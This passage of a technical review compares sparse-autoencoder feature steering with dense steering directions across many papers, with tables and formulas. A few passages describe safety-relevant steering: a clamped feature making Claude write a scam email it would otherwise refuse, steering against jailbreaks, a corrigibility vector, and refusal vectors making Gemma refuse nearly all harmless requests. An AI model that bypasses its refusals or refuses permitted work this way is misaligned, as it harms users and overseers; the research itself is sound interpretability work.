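The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, using the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The size of the gain depends on the starting point.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
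| SAE features, rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference-in-means, as AxBench reported it | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported it | 0.630 | 0.401 |

The scores with the strictest filter are 2.9 and 3.4 times AxBench's own SAE scores, but 1.9 and 1.2 times the scores from the rerun. At layer 31, most of the improvement over AxBench's scores was present before any filtering.

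The paper suggests that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain why the rerun scored so much higher with the same features. The order of averaging probably matters too. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each response and then averages over responses, while the rerun averages each rating over five responses first and then takes the harmonic mean. If one response gets 2 for the concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2, both score 0 by AxBench's method. By the rerun's method, the average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, and the score is 1.2. Averaging first can never give a lower score, and it raises the score most when steering produces either the concept or a relevant answer but not both. The filtered scores therefore can't be compared directly with AxBench's scores for the dense directions.

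Filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the average, because each AxBench concept came with one feature and the paper describes no step for replacing features that fail the test. The scores for difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 still cover every concept, including the hard ones. Features that strongly promote particular words may well belong to concepts that are easy to steer toward with any method.

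Some single features steer well, and the output score can find them with little compute and no labelled examples. Another such test ranks features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. But steering towards a given concept requires a good feature for *that* concept, and the output score alone can't supply one.

### Choosing features with labels

Wu and colleagues used labelled examples, the obvious way to choose a feature for a concept, and their score fell slightly. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later got much better results with a different procedure.

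Their labels are the tags that users attach to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. For each post and each SAE feature, they compute the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and they predict that the post carries a given tag whenever this share exceeds a threshold. They then count the correct predictions (TP), the false alarms (FP) and the posts missed (FN), and score the match between feature and tag as

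$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + c\,FP + FN}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag and $\pi_0$ is a constant. With $c=1$ this is the ordinary F1 score, which favours common tags over rare ones. The factor $c$ corrects for that by treating every tag as if it were equally common. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. If 1% of posts carry a tag, $c$ is then about 10, so one false alarm costs as much as ten missed posts. This pushes the threshold up, and a feature matches a tag only if it stays active through a good part of the post. They suspect that this works because users tag the main topic and leave out whatever they mention in passing.

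The pipeline drops tags that appear on fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then keeps the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. Jørgensen and Hansen steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 by clamping each feature to a value chosen for it, and rated the answers as AxBench does. They had tuned the pipeline on layer 32 only, so layer 17 is a check on overfitting. For example, with the alcohol feature turned up, the model was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then added a warning about excessive drinking, and this answer scored 1.5 out of 2.

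On several forums, the features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, which was about 0.6 on this model and well above its scores for difference-in-means. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on the new tags, and it still did better overall, although the features nearly matched it on the rating for the concept alone. They describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, and don't recommend it over prompting in practice. When they tried to repeat the result on Llama-3.1-8B, the features did not steer well.

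Removing the output-score filter made little difference, so matching features to tags by their activations alone was nearly enough. This seems to conflict with the claim in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that activations help little in finding features to steer with. The conflict may arise because the procedures use activations differently. AxBench's label-based selection used a feature's highest activation anywhere in a text, so it could select a feature that fires on a single word. Requiring activity across a whole post favours features that track a topic, and these may be the ones that later layers use to keep the text on that topic.

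The main experiments used the sparsest SAEs available, with about ten features active per token, but less sparse SAEs steered about as well. If clean decomposition weakened steering, the sparsest SAEs should have produced the weakest features. This result is only mild evidence against that conjecture, because the steering vector is a single dictionary entry in either case.

If one feature chosen with labels steers as well as a dense direction built from the same labels, then dense directions owe their lead to supervision rather than breadth, and the case for entanglement disappears. Jørgensen and Hansen's results fit that explanation but don't test it, because they computed no dense directions from the Stack Exchange posts. Their figures for LoRA and difference-in-means come from AxBench's concepts. Their own concepts are the 50 tags that the SAE matched best, so their average excludes tags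 without a good feature. The tags are also simpler than AxBench's descriptions, and prompting also scored higher on them than on AxBench's concepts.

When Jørgensen and Hansen rated features against their old automatic descriptions, the selected features still scored higher than randomly chosen ones. Simpler wording therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the pipeline does find features that steer better than average. Nobody has yet shown that these features steer better than a dense direction for the same concept. Researchers can also compute a dense direction for any concept they have examples of, even if the SAE has no feature for it.

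### Both vectors from the same examples

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) comes closer to a fair test because it derives both vectors from the same pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair includes an instruction, such as to answer in JSON, or a few worked examples of step-by-step maths, and the other leaves this out. The dense direction is the average difference in activations within the pairs. To choose a sparse feature, Xie lists the SAE features most active at the last token of each prompt, keeps those that are often listed with the instruction or examples but not without them, and steers with one.

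On the maths problems, steering with a constant coefficient made the model repeat one word. Xie therefore reduced the coefficient as the answer got longer, using $\alpha_t = \alpha/(1+\omega t)^k$, where $t$ is the number of tokens written so far and $\omega$ and $k$ set how fast the coefficient shrinks. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, or of answers in the required format.

| Task | Model | No steering | Difference-in-means | One SAE feature |
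|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | Gemma-2-2B | 5.76 | 13.04 | **18.88** |
| ASDIV (maths) | Gemma-2-2B | 49.23 | 50.25 | **55.98** |
| MAWPS (maths) | Gemma-2-2B | 56.37 | 58.16 | **69.49** |
| SVAMP (maths) | Gemma-2-2B | 39.70 | 42.20 | **43.50** |
| GSM8K (maths) | Gemma-2-9B | 22.37 | **58.68** | 52.16 |
| ASDIV (maths) | Gemma-2-9B | 73.13 | 74.71 | **76.93** |
| MAWPS (maths) | Gemma-2-9B | 80.82 | 82.90 | **85.47** |
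| SVAMP (maths) | Gemma-2-9B | 64.70 | 56.00 | **70.80** |
| JSON format | Gemma-2-9B-it | – | **97.56** | 43.90 |
| All lowercase | Gemma-2-9B-it | 0 | **95.56** | 92.22 |
| All uppercase | Gemma-2-9B-it | 0 | 65.52 | **81.61** |

The SAE feature did better than the dense direction in seven of the eight maths comparisons. The paper's abstract says SAE features match the dense direction at following instructions, which somewhat overstates their performance given the result on JSON. The two were mostly level at getting the model to answer in one of ten languages.

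The maths results are weaker evidence than they look, because both vectors worked mainly by changing the first word of the answer. On Gemma-2-9B, the dense direction made answers begin with "First", and adding "First" to the prompt gave 58.15% on GSM8K, almost the same as steering. Adding the word also gave 57.40% on SVAMP, so it accounts for most of the harm there. On Gemma-2-2B, the SAE feature's scores were all within 0.7 points of those from adding "Since". The results therefore largely compare opening words, and a single feature should be enough to produce one word.

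Formatting is closer to the kind of behaviour that the argument from joint reading was made for. An answer in JSON needs braces, quotation marks and named fields in the right places. Xie found three SAE features related to JSON, and steering with them one at a time gave 43.90%, 25.61% and 0%, while the dense direction reached 97.56%. For instructions to include or avoid a particular word, the same features were active with and without the instruction, so there was no candidate feature to steer with.

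The uppercase result supports the complaint about selection. The feature that beat the dense direction has an automatic description about rules and conditions in user agreements, so nobody searching the descriptions for "uppercase" would have chosen it. But none of these results shows which kind of vector steers more at equal strength. For the formatting tasks, Xie used a coefficient of 2 for the dense direction and 200 for the SAE feature, and these can't be compared without knowing the vectors' lengths.

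Before AxBench, Anthropic had reported that single features outperformed dense directions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized model. Turning up one feature could produce quite complex behaviour. For instance, when they clamped a feature for scam emails to ten times its maximum activation, the model wrote a fraudulent request for a million dollars that it would otherwise have refused.

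For a few such features, Templeton and colleagues took the handful of positive and negative examples that had led them to the feature and subtracted the negative examples' activations from the positive ones' to get a dense direction. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them most. Adding the directions usually failed to change the behaviour as intended, even where the feature had worked. The researchers describe these as case studies with very few examples, say the results don't show that such vectors are useless in general, and leave open whether the features' advantage matters in practice.

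The caution seems right. With so few prompts, accidental differences between them can strongly affect a dense direction, whereas an SAE has already learned its directions from a large body of text. AxBench gave difference-in-means 144 examples per concept, and there it outperformed the SAE features. A sparse feature may be the better choice when labelled examples are scarce.

### One feature against several

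Anthropic followed the paper with a public demonstration of a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into nearly everything it wrote. An attempt to repeat this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the Eiffel Tower instead, also compared steering with one feature to steering with several. It used AxBench's three ratings with a different judge model.

Steering with a single feature in layer 15 worked best when the added vector was about half as long as a typical activation at that layer. Slightly shorter vectors had no effect on many prompts, and longer ones soon produced gibberish. The average score over 400 instructions was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for a model prompted to mention the tower. Clamping the feature instead of adding it increased mentions of the tower, and penalising repeated words made the text more fluent.

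A search of Llama's SAEs found 19 features for the Eiffel Tower across seven layers. The experimenter optimized the coefficients of two of them, in layers 15 and 19, and then of eight, spread over layers 11 to 23. The gain over one feature was marginal, with slightly better fluency and relevance but a slightly lower rating for the concept. The ratings were noisy, so the optimization may have missed better settings. The features may also be duplicates of one another, and the texts that most activate the ones in layers 15 and 19 do overlap. If they are duplicates, the result has little bearing on whether steering with several features helps, because the argument for doing so assumed that the features have different functions.

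Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, compared one feature with many on a less narrow behaviour. A knowledge conflict arises when a text in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, and the aim is to make the model answer from the text. An earlier method, SPARE, ranks SAE features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activation $Z_i$ reveals about whether the model will follow the text ($Y$):

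$$I(Z_i;Y) = \sum_{z,\,y} P(z,y)\,\log\frac{P(z,y)}{P(z)\,P(y)}$$

SPARE then steers with the top features that together account for a set share of the total, which can mean more than 50 features in a single layer. Zhang and colleagues call this mass steering.

They tried the features that promote following the text one at a time, on 200 development examples, at layers 30 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Most had little effect, but some corrected more answers alone than mass steering did with all of them. At layer 30, the most effective feature ranked fairly low by mutual information, so a method that selects features by that ranking must also include many weak ones to reach it. This fits the earlier linear calculation, in which an equal mix of 50 features beats a single relevant one at the same length only if more than about seven of the 50 matter.

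Picking the best of dozens of features on the same 200 examples somewhat exaggerates its lead. The feature also beat a bundle of SAE features chosen by correlation, which is broad but isn't a dense direction computed from activations. The result is evidence against breadth for its own sake, but it doesn't show how difference-in-means would have done on the same questions.

Zhang and colleagues also used several features. They amplified each candidate in turn, recorded which other features rose most, and favoured those that many others activated. On Gemma-2-9B, this left eight features across several layers. On test questions where the model had ignored the text, the eight raised accuracy to 79.33% on one dataset and 75.83% on another, compared with 69.50% and 43.00% for SPARE. The eight together also did better than any one of them alone.

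## The case for combining a few relevant features

A view between these two is that a behaviour often needs several relevant features, and that anything else in a dense direction is noise. This is consistent with the earlier linear calculation, where an equal mix of $n$ features beats a single one if more than $\sqrt n$ of them are relevant, and becomes stronger still when the irrelevant ones are removed. A dense direction could then steer better than one feature because it combines several relevant features, even though the irrelevant ones weaken it.

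If the entanglement conjecture is right, removing features from a steering vector should weaken its effect even when the vector's length is kept the same, whereas the middle view implies that this should happen only if the removed features mattered to the behaviour.

There is noise to remove. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, found that features active on a great many texts, and so not specific to any behaviour, tended to dominate the difference between positive and negative examples. Xie found the same kind of feature. The most active features on prompts asking for JSON included one for API requests and one for programming concepts, but both were also active without the instruction, and steering with them did not help produce that format.

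### How splitting makes one feature too narrow

An SAE with a small dictionary may have one feature for a concept, while a larger SAE trained on the same model has several, each covering some of the concept's uses. The penalty on active features can cause this splitting. Suppose $g$ is a direction for anger in general and $s_1$ a direction for customer complaints, both of length 1 and perpendicular, and the activation on an angry complaint contains $g+s_1$. A dictionary with separate directions for $g$ and $s_1$ needs two entries of 1, so the $\|z\|_1$ penalty is 2. A dictionary with the merged direction $(g+s_1)/\sqrt2$ needs one entry of $\sqrt2$, so the penalty is about 1.41. An SAE with a large enough dictionary may therefore learn "anger in complaints", "anger in arguments" and so on, and have no feature for anger in general.

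Steering with one of these merged features pushes the model towards complaints as hard as it pushes towards anger. Now add up $n$ of them, with perpendicular contexts, and scale the sum to length 1. Its component along $g$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+1}}$$

or 0.71 for one feature, 0.82 for two, 0.89 for four and 0.95 for ten. The anger adds up while the contexts partly average out. Most of the improvement comes from the first few features, and no number of them can do better than about 1.4 times a single one. The combination is also broad only by the SAE's count, since it approximates the single direction $g$.

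Liu and colleagues found signs of splitting in a sentiment task. They trained a linear probe on the same activations they used to rank features, and measured how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's. The match fell steeply with rank, but several low-ranked features still pointed in much the same direction as the probe. The researchers suggest that the concept is split across features, some of which respond strongly to the examples and others hardly at all. If so, a method that takes only the top-ranked features will miss others that could help.

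### Amplifying the features that separate the examples

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use an SAE to clean up the examples before computing a dense direction from them. Each feature gets a score, which is high if its average activation $\bar a$ differs a lot between the positive and negative examples and varies little within each set:

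$$s_j = \frac{|\bar a_{+,j}-\bar a_{-,j}|}{\sigma_{+,j}^2+\sigma_{-,j}^2}$$

One method multiplies the activations of the $k$ highest-scoring SAE features by a factor $m$ between 10 and 100 and leaves the others unchanged. It then decodes the result, adds back the SAE's reconstruction error, and computes difference-in-means or a linear probe as usual.

Because the decoder is linear, the new difference-in-means vector is just the old one plus extra weight on the chosen set $I_k$:

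$$v' = v + (m-1)\sum_{j\in I_k}(\bar a_{+,j}-\bar a_{-,j})\,d_j$$

The method therefore deletes no part of $v$, although a large $m$ has nearly the same effect as deleting everything except the chosen features. If those features account for 20% of the squared length of $v$ and are perpendicular to the rest, multiplying them by 20 raises their share to 99%.

On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average success rate over six behaviours from 19.0% to 25.7% for difference-in-means and from 9.7% to 18.7% for the linear probe. (The success rate is the share of answers showing the behaviour with steering, minus the share without.) The answers stayed about as relevant as before. The abstract reports gains of 4 to 16 points, but the difference-in-means vector gained only 2 for corrigibility. With 50 test prompts per behaviour, a typical gain of six points amounts to three answers. The amplified vectors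 were also tuned over 35 combinations of $k$ and $m$, while the plain ones were tuned only for steering strength. The experiments did not include steering with a single feature for comparison.

To check that the other features are noise, Zhao and colleagues amplified those instead. Steering success generally fell as the amplification factor rose, though in some cases it held up, which they attributed to relevant features outside the top $k$. The test shows that the low-ranked features are worse than the top ones, but it multiplied them by 20 or more. At their natural size, they could still be harmless or even somewhat useful.

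### Targeting effects instead of features

Adding a feature's direction doesn't always produce more of that feature. For example, one of the month features in Gemma-2-2B fires on the month in dates like "1st of January", but turning it up makes the model write the digits of years. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) address this in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* by learning which features each vector produces.

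They add a steering vector, let the model write short texts, feed those texts back through the model and record how much more active each SAE feature is than on unsteered text. After doing this for 50,000 vectors, they fit a linear map

$$\hat y = xM + b$$

from the steering vector $x$ to the predicted change $\hat y$ in every feature, where $b$ is the part of the change that doesn't depend on $x$. To raise feature $j$, they use

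$$s = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|}$$

scaled to length 1. Column $M_j$ is the direction in which the predicted effect on feature $j$ grows fastest. The second term subtracts the direction that would reinforce $b$, the side effects common to all steering. Although the target is one feature, $s$ can have components on any number of them.

Soo and colleagues kept the linear map but used it to target several features at once. They encoded the positive and negative examples with the SAE and took the difference between the two averages. They then dropped every feature with an activation density above 1%, along with features that activate most strongly on the marker at the start of each text. Of the remaining features, they kept those with the largest increases and decreases, using a sweep to choose how many of each, and looked for the vector that produces this whole pattern.

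All the methods were tested on nine topics, such as anger, London and weddings. The steering vectors were scaled to the same length before a coefficient was applied. A judge model rated each text from 0 to 1 on how well it showed the topic and from 0 to 1 on how coherent it was, and the score is the product of the two ratings.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.220 | 0.273 |
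| Direction of one SAE feature | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| Learned vector, one target feature | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| Learned vector, several target features | 0.470 | 0.398 |

The last method scores highest on both models. On each, about 70% of its lead over the single feature comes from replacing the feature's own direction with the learned vector for the same feature, and the remaining 30% comes from widening the target by combining features. London is an extreme case, where the feature's direction scored 0.004 on the smaller model and the learned vector for that feature scored 0.557. A single feature may therefore be a good target even if its decoder direction is a poor steering vector.

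The filtered method's lead over contrastive activation addition does not show that the filtering helped, because the learned map alone also beats that method on average. On the larger model, the plain dense direction scored highest for anger, Christianity and conspiracy theories. For these topics, which are broader than London or weddings, filtering may remove something useful, or the map may be less accurate.

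### Putting split concepts back together

If splitting scatters a concept over similar features, one remedy is to search for them. Liu and colleagues start from any ranking of features and form a pool of more candidates than the $k$ features they want. They take the highest-ranked feature as a core feature and add its nearest neighbours in the pool by cosine similarity. They repeat this down the ranking until they have $k$ features. They multiply each neighbour's weight by its similarity to the closest core feature, so loosely related neighbours count for less.

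They applied this to four existing ways of ranking features. The table gives success rates in percent, with the two SAE columns averaged over the four rankings.

| Model | Task | Contrastive activation addition | Top-ranked features | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Following the text in a knowledge conflict | 63.6 | 69.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Sentiment | 45.0 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
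| Llama-2-7B | Detoxification | 67.9 | 75.7 | 78.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Following the text in a knowledge conflict | 60.3 | 59.0 | 59.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Sentiment | 42.5 | 47.2 | 48.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Detoxification | 70.8 | 72.9 | 74.2 |

Adding neighbours helped in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking, but by only 1.4 points on average, and fluency barely changed. The larger gap is between the dense direction and the selected features. On Llama, even the top-ranked features without neighbours beat the dense direction by 6 to 10 points. On Gemma their lead is smaller, and the dense direction is slightly ahead on knowledge conflicts. The comparison doesn't include steering with a single feature, so it doesn't show how much the first feature does by itself.

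It is also doubtful that the neighbours are pieces of one concept. For detoxification, a core feature for strong frustration or anger had plausible neighbours, profanity and negative emotions, with cosines of about 0.2. But the closest matches look unrelated. A feature for medical test results was paired with one for punctuation marks (0.44), and one for differing values in relationships with one for women's health in the workplace (0.54). The automatic descriptions may be wrong. If they are right, a high cosine is poor evidence that the SAE has split a concept, and part of the gain has another cause.

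### Choosing features as a set

Adding a feature's neighbours makes sense if each contributes something new rather than duplicating the others. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) builds the set one feature at a time, taking account of the features already in it.

The method describes a collection of texts by how often each SAE feature fires on it. If feature $i$ fires with probability $p_A$ on one collection and $p_B$ on another, the difference between them is

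$$j_i = H\!\left(\frac{p_A+p_B}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_A)+H(p_B)}{2}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. This is 0 if the feature fires equally often on both and reaches its maximum of 1 bit if it always fires on one and never on the other. Adding up $j_i$ over all features gives the distance between the two collections, and the aim is a steering vector that brings the model's firing rates closer to those of the target texts. Near the starting point, a quadratic formula approximates how this distance changes when one adds a list of feature amounts $z$:

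$$\tilde J(z) = t^{\top}z + \tfrac12 z^{\top}Qz$$

Here $t$ gives the first-order effect of each feature, and $Q$ gives the second-order effects, including those between features. At each step, Morise adds the feature that lowers $\tilde J$ most after the amounts of the features already chosen are adjusted to it. A near-duplicate of a chosen feature therefore usually adds little. Morise also uses a second measure of the same kind to exclude features that would take the model too far from ordinary text.

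The main test was to make a model ask one of seven kinds of question about a topic, such as one about causes or alternatives, without naming the kind in the prompt. With 100 features, Gemma-2-9B asked the intended kind of question 86.5% of the time on average at layer 20 and 94.6% at layer 31. A reimplementation of Zhao and colleagues' method reached 85.8% and 88.4%, and prompting reached 82.0%. About three quarters of the lead at layer 31 comes from questions about scope, so it's hard to say how much choosing features jointly helps in general. The comparison didn't include a plain dense direction or a single feature.

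A smaller experiment on safety raises a problem for the idea of separating relevant features from noise. Morise steered a model with ten features to make it respond more safely to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals. Judges rated the responses higher overall than those from the other selection methods. Four of the ten features were obviously connected to safety, firing for example on "I cannot provide a". The other six fired on phrases like "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", so someone pruning features by description would have removed them. Many of the features that ranked high for steering also fired about equally often on harmful and harmless responses, so they would have ranked low on the score that Zhao and colleagues use.

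### Pairs of features that interact

So far, combining features has meant adding their directions. But a concept may be more than the sum of its parts, as "Starbucks" is more than "star" plus "coffee". Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, give the decoder extra terms for features that are active together:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + \lambda_2\sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\,b_{ij} + \dots$$

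The direction $b_{ij}$ applies only when features $i$ and $j$ are both active, and a further term does the same for three features active together. A shared low-dimensional space keeps the number of parameters manageable. If such interactions matter for steering, two features together could achieve what neither can alone, and the simple sums used so far would underestimate the effect of combining features.

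The steering test on GPT-2 Small covered 27 concepts with 12 prompts each, for a total of 324 prompt-concept pairs. For each pair, the experimenters added two feature directions at layer 8 and checked how high the target word ranked among the model's next-token predictions. Compared with no steering, PolySAE's directions improved the rank for 230 pairs and worsened it for 3. They beat an ordinary SAE's directions on 21 of the 27 concepts. For instance, when steered with PolySAE's features for Canada and oil, the model completed a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL", while the ordinary SAE's directions produced "Trans Mountain pipeline".

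The PolySAE experiment steered with $d_i+d_j$, the sum of two feature directions, rather than the interaction direction $b_{ij}$, so it doesn't establish the paper's claim that the learned interaction directions steer the model. It also didn't test $d_i$ or $d_j$ alone, so it can't show that two features work better than one. The result does suggest that allowing for interactions during training gives the SAE better individual directions. Their sum had an average cosine of 0.37 with a difference-in-means vector for the same concept, against 0.31 for the ordinary SAE. However, the concepts came from examples of interactions that PolySAE had learned, which gives it an advantage.

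### Whether removing features weakens steering

Removing features from a steering vector mostly doesn't harm steering, as long as the right ones stay. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers the best comparison for this purpose because it gives the filtered vector the same length as the dense one. The method encodes safe and unsafe answers with an SAE, keeps the features that are both sufficiently more active and more often active on the safe answers, and rebuilds a vector from them. Below, safety is the average rate of successful defence on two tests, and maths is accuracy on GSM8K, both in percent.

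| Model | Safety, dense | Safety, filtered | Maths, dense | Maths, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.88 | 83.45 | 68.54 | 65.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 95.12 | 97.56 | 75.21 | 71.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.74 | 72.23 | 44.35 | 39.35 |

At equal length, removing features made steering slightly stronger on all three models, contrary to the conjecture's prediction. AxBench's SAE method, which steers with a single feature in that benchmark, scored close to the dense direction and below the filtered vector on each model. But the filter let many features through, with both thresholds set at the top 35% position, so this is not evidence that a *few* features are enough. The formula also adds the SAE's constant decoder bias to the vector, whereas taking a difference between examples would cancel it. The filtered vector also did more damage to maths performance, so filtering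 did not make the steering more selective in every respect.

Experiments that vary the number of features also support using only a few. In the sweep by Liu and colleagues, success levelled off or fell as the number of features $k$ grew. When they used ten times as many features for detoxification on Gemma-2-2B, success fell by 1.4 to 3.3 points, depending on how they ranked the features. They also kept the top 50 of 100 features and replaced the other 50 with a random draw from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 draws beat the original 100 features, so even a moderately sized set contains features worth replacing.

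Removing the neighbours of the core features, leaving only the core, lowered steering success by 3.1 to 6.0 points. Replacing the neighbours with random features from the pool still left success 2.0 to 6.1 points lower than with the neighbours included, so the number of features alone can't explain what the neighbours add. However, changing the set may also change the length of the vector, which could account for part of the gap.

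The number of features needed depends on the behaviour. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) amplifies features associated with a target language while a model answers questions in it. On its validation set of multilingual commonsense questions, accuracy varied little beyond two or three features. Zhao and colleagues tried using up to 50,000 of 131,072 features on Llama and found no simple relation between the number used and how well the vector steered towards an emotion.

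## How much of a strong direction's effect survives pruning

Wang and colleagues' filtered vectors steered slightly better than the dense ones, but a simpler form of pruning, tried in 2024, often made steering worse. Researchers passed a finished steering vector through an SAE as if it were an ordinary activation, then steered with the reconstruction. Task vectors make a model carry out a task without examples in the prompt. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* reports that reconstructed task vectors were much worse than the originals at getting a model to translate from English to Spanish.

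An SAE keeps only some of a vector's components. If the vector loses its effect, that effect may not have been in the many small components the SAE dropped, because an SAE can also destroy the effect of a vector that has very few components. The loss alone therefore does not support the entanglement conjecture.

### Why reconstructions fail

The same paper traces the failures to two causes, using a corrigibility vector for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. The vector comes from 340 contrasting pairs of texts at layer 14. The experimenters encoded it with an SAE and, for comparison, also encoded a vector of zeros, which contains no features at all. These were the most active features:

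| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Any activity on the zero vector must come from the encoder's bias, the constant $b_{\text{enc}}$ that the encoder adds regardless of the input. Steering vectors are much shorter than activations, so the bias outweighs them. Only one of the five features that seem to make up the corrigibility vector, 12695, is clearly active because of the vector itself. The reconstruction is therefore largely what the SAE would produce for any short vector, and there is no reason to expect it to make a model more corrigible.

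Making the vector longer before encoding it doesn't solve this. Activations have a part that hardly depends on the text and points strongly away from feature 4888. The SAE's learned bias of 86.20 for this feature cancels that constant part, bringing the feature's input to about zero on ordinary text. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes the constant part, so the bias has nothing to cancel, and scaling up the difference can't restore the constant part.

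The other cause, described earlier, is that a ReLU encoder loses negative entries. This affects many features here, because 51.2% of the features active on either half of the corrigibility pairs were more active on the half without the behaviour.

Two features are enough to show the damage. Let their directions be $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(-0.8,\,0.6)$, which have a cosine similarity of −0.8, and let the steering vector be $v=-5a=(-5,0)$. It turns down one feature and does nothing else, so no vector could be less entangled. Suppose the encoder has no bias and simply takes the inner product with each direction before applying the ReLU:

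$$v\cdot a=-5\;\to\;0,\qquad v\cdot b=4\;\to\;4$$

The decoder then returns $4b=(-3.2,\,2.4)$, which recovers 64% of $v$ by the measure defined earlier. If the behaviour changes only when the activation moves at least 4 units against $a$, the original vector works and the reconstruction has no effect. Someone who saw only this outcome might wrongly conclude that $v$ promotes feature $b$ and that the missing 36% consists of many small components that the steering depends on.

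The corrigibility vector contains a real pair like this. Feature 14004 is active mainly on the prompts without the behaviour, so the vector points away from it. Feature 3517 has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with feature 14004, and it appears in the decomposition although it rarely fires on either kind of prompt. A failed reconstruction is therefore not evidence for or against a vector's effect being spread over many features, since the encoder would distort broad and narrow vectors alike.

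### A task vector made of ten features

The post *Extracting SAE task features for ICL* (2024), which reported the translation failure, also describes a way to avoid it. The method starts from the SAE's encoding of the task vector, then adjusts the coefficients by gradient descent to make the correct answers more likely. This cut the number of active features from about 100 to about 10 and produced a better task vector.

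*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) also reports that a sparse sum of SAE features approximates task vectors well. Some of these features represent which task to carry out, and adding their directions can make the model do it without examples.

These vectors steer well and take few features to describe, so they are counterexamples to the inverse relation. The ten-feature vector's lead over the original is less informative, because gradient descent tuned its coefficients to the task. AxBench showed a similar gap between ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means, but both of those vectors were dense, and training accounted for the gap. Tasks like translation may also be unusually easy to describe with a few features, since the model has to identify one well-defined operation, and sycophancy or tone could well need more features.

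### Sparse in coordinates or sparse in features

One can also prune a vector without any SAE, by setting some of its coordinates to zero. The coordinates are the individual numbers that make up the residual stream, of which Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072. They aren't features, and a feature's direction usually has components on many of them. Take four coordinates and four perpendicular features:

$$f_1=\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad f_2=\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)$$

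$$f_3=\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad f_4=\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

A vector can be sparse in features without being sparse in coordinates, and vice versa. For example, steering with $f_1$ uses one feature but changes all four coordinates, while steering with $(1,0,0,0)$ changes one coordinate but uses all four features equally, because it equals $\tfrac12(f_1+f_2+f_3+f_4)$.

Removing coordinates can even make a vector act along more features. If we set the last two coordinates of $f_1$ to zero, we get $\tfrac12(1,1,0,0)=\tfrac12 f_1+\tfrac12 f_2$. This halves the push along $f_1$ and adds an equal push along $f_2$. A single feature therefore loses its effect gradually as we remove its coordinates, and it can gain side effects. If a steering vector still works after losing many coordinates, its effect must be spread over coordinates, but that is also true of most single features.

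### Refusal vectors with most of their coordinates removed

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, pruned refusal vectors for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They used difference-in-means vectors for all three models, and also two kinds of trained vector for Gemma and Llama. They removed coordinates at random, smallest first, or least influential first. To measure influence, they increased the vector from zero to full strength in ten steps and averaged how sensitive the model's choice of next token was to each coordinate.

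According to their summary, the vectors kept most of their effect after losing about 40% of their coordinates at random, or about 80% if the smallest were removed first. When the least influential were removed first, the vectors could lose between 85% and 96%, depending on the model, and still keep most of their effect. The figures below show the percentage of 200 harmless requests that Gemma refused when the difference-in-means vector was added to make it refuse more. Without steering, it refused 1%.

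| Coordinates removed | At random | Smallest first | Least influential first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 33% | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 53% | 97 | 100 | 99.5 |
| 84% | 12.5 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| 95% | 12.5 | 52 | 93.5 |
| 98% | 2 | 12.5 | 60 |
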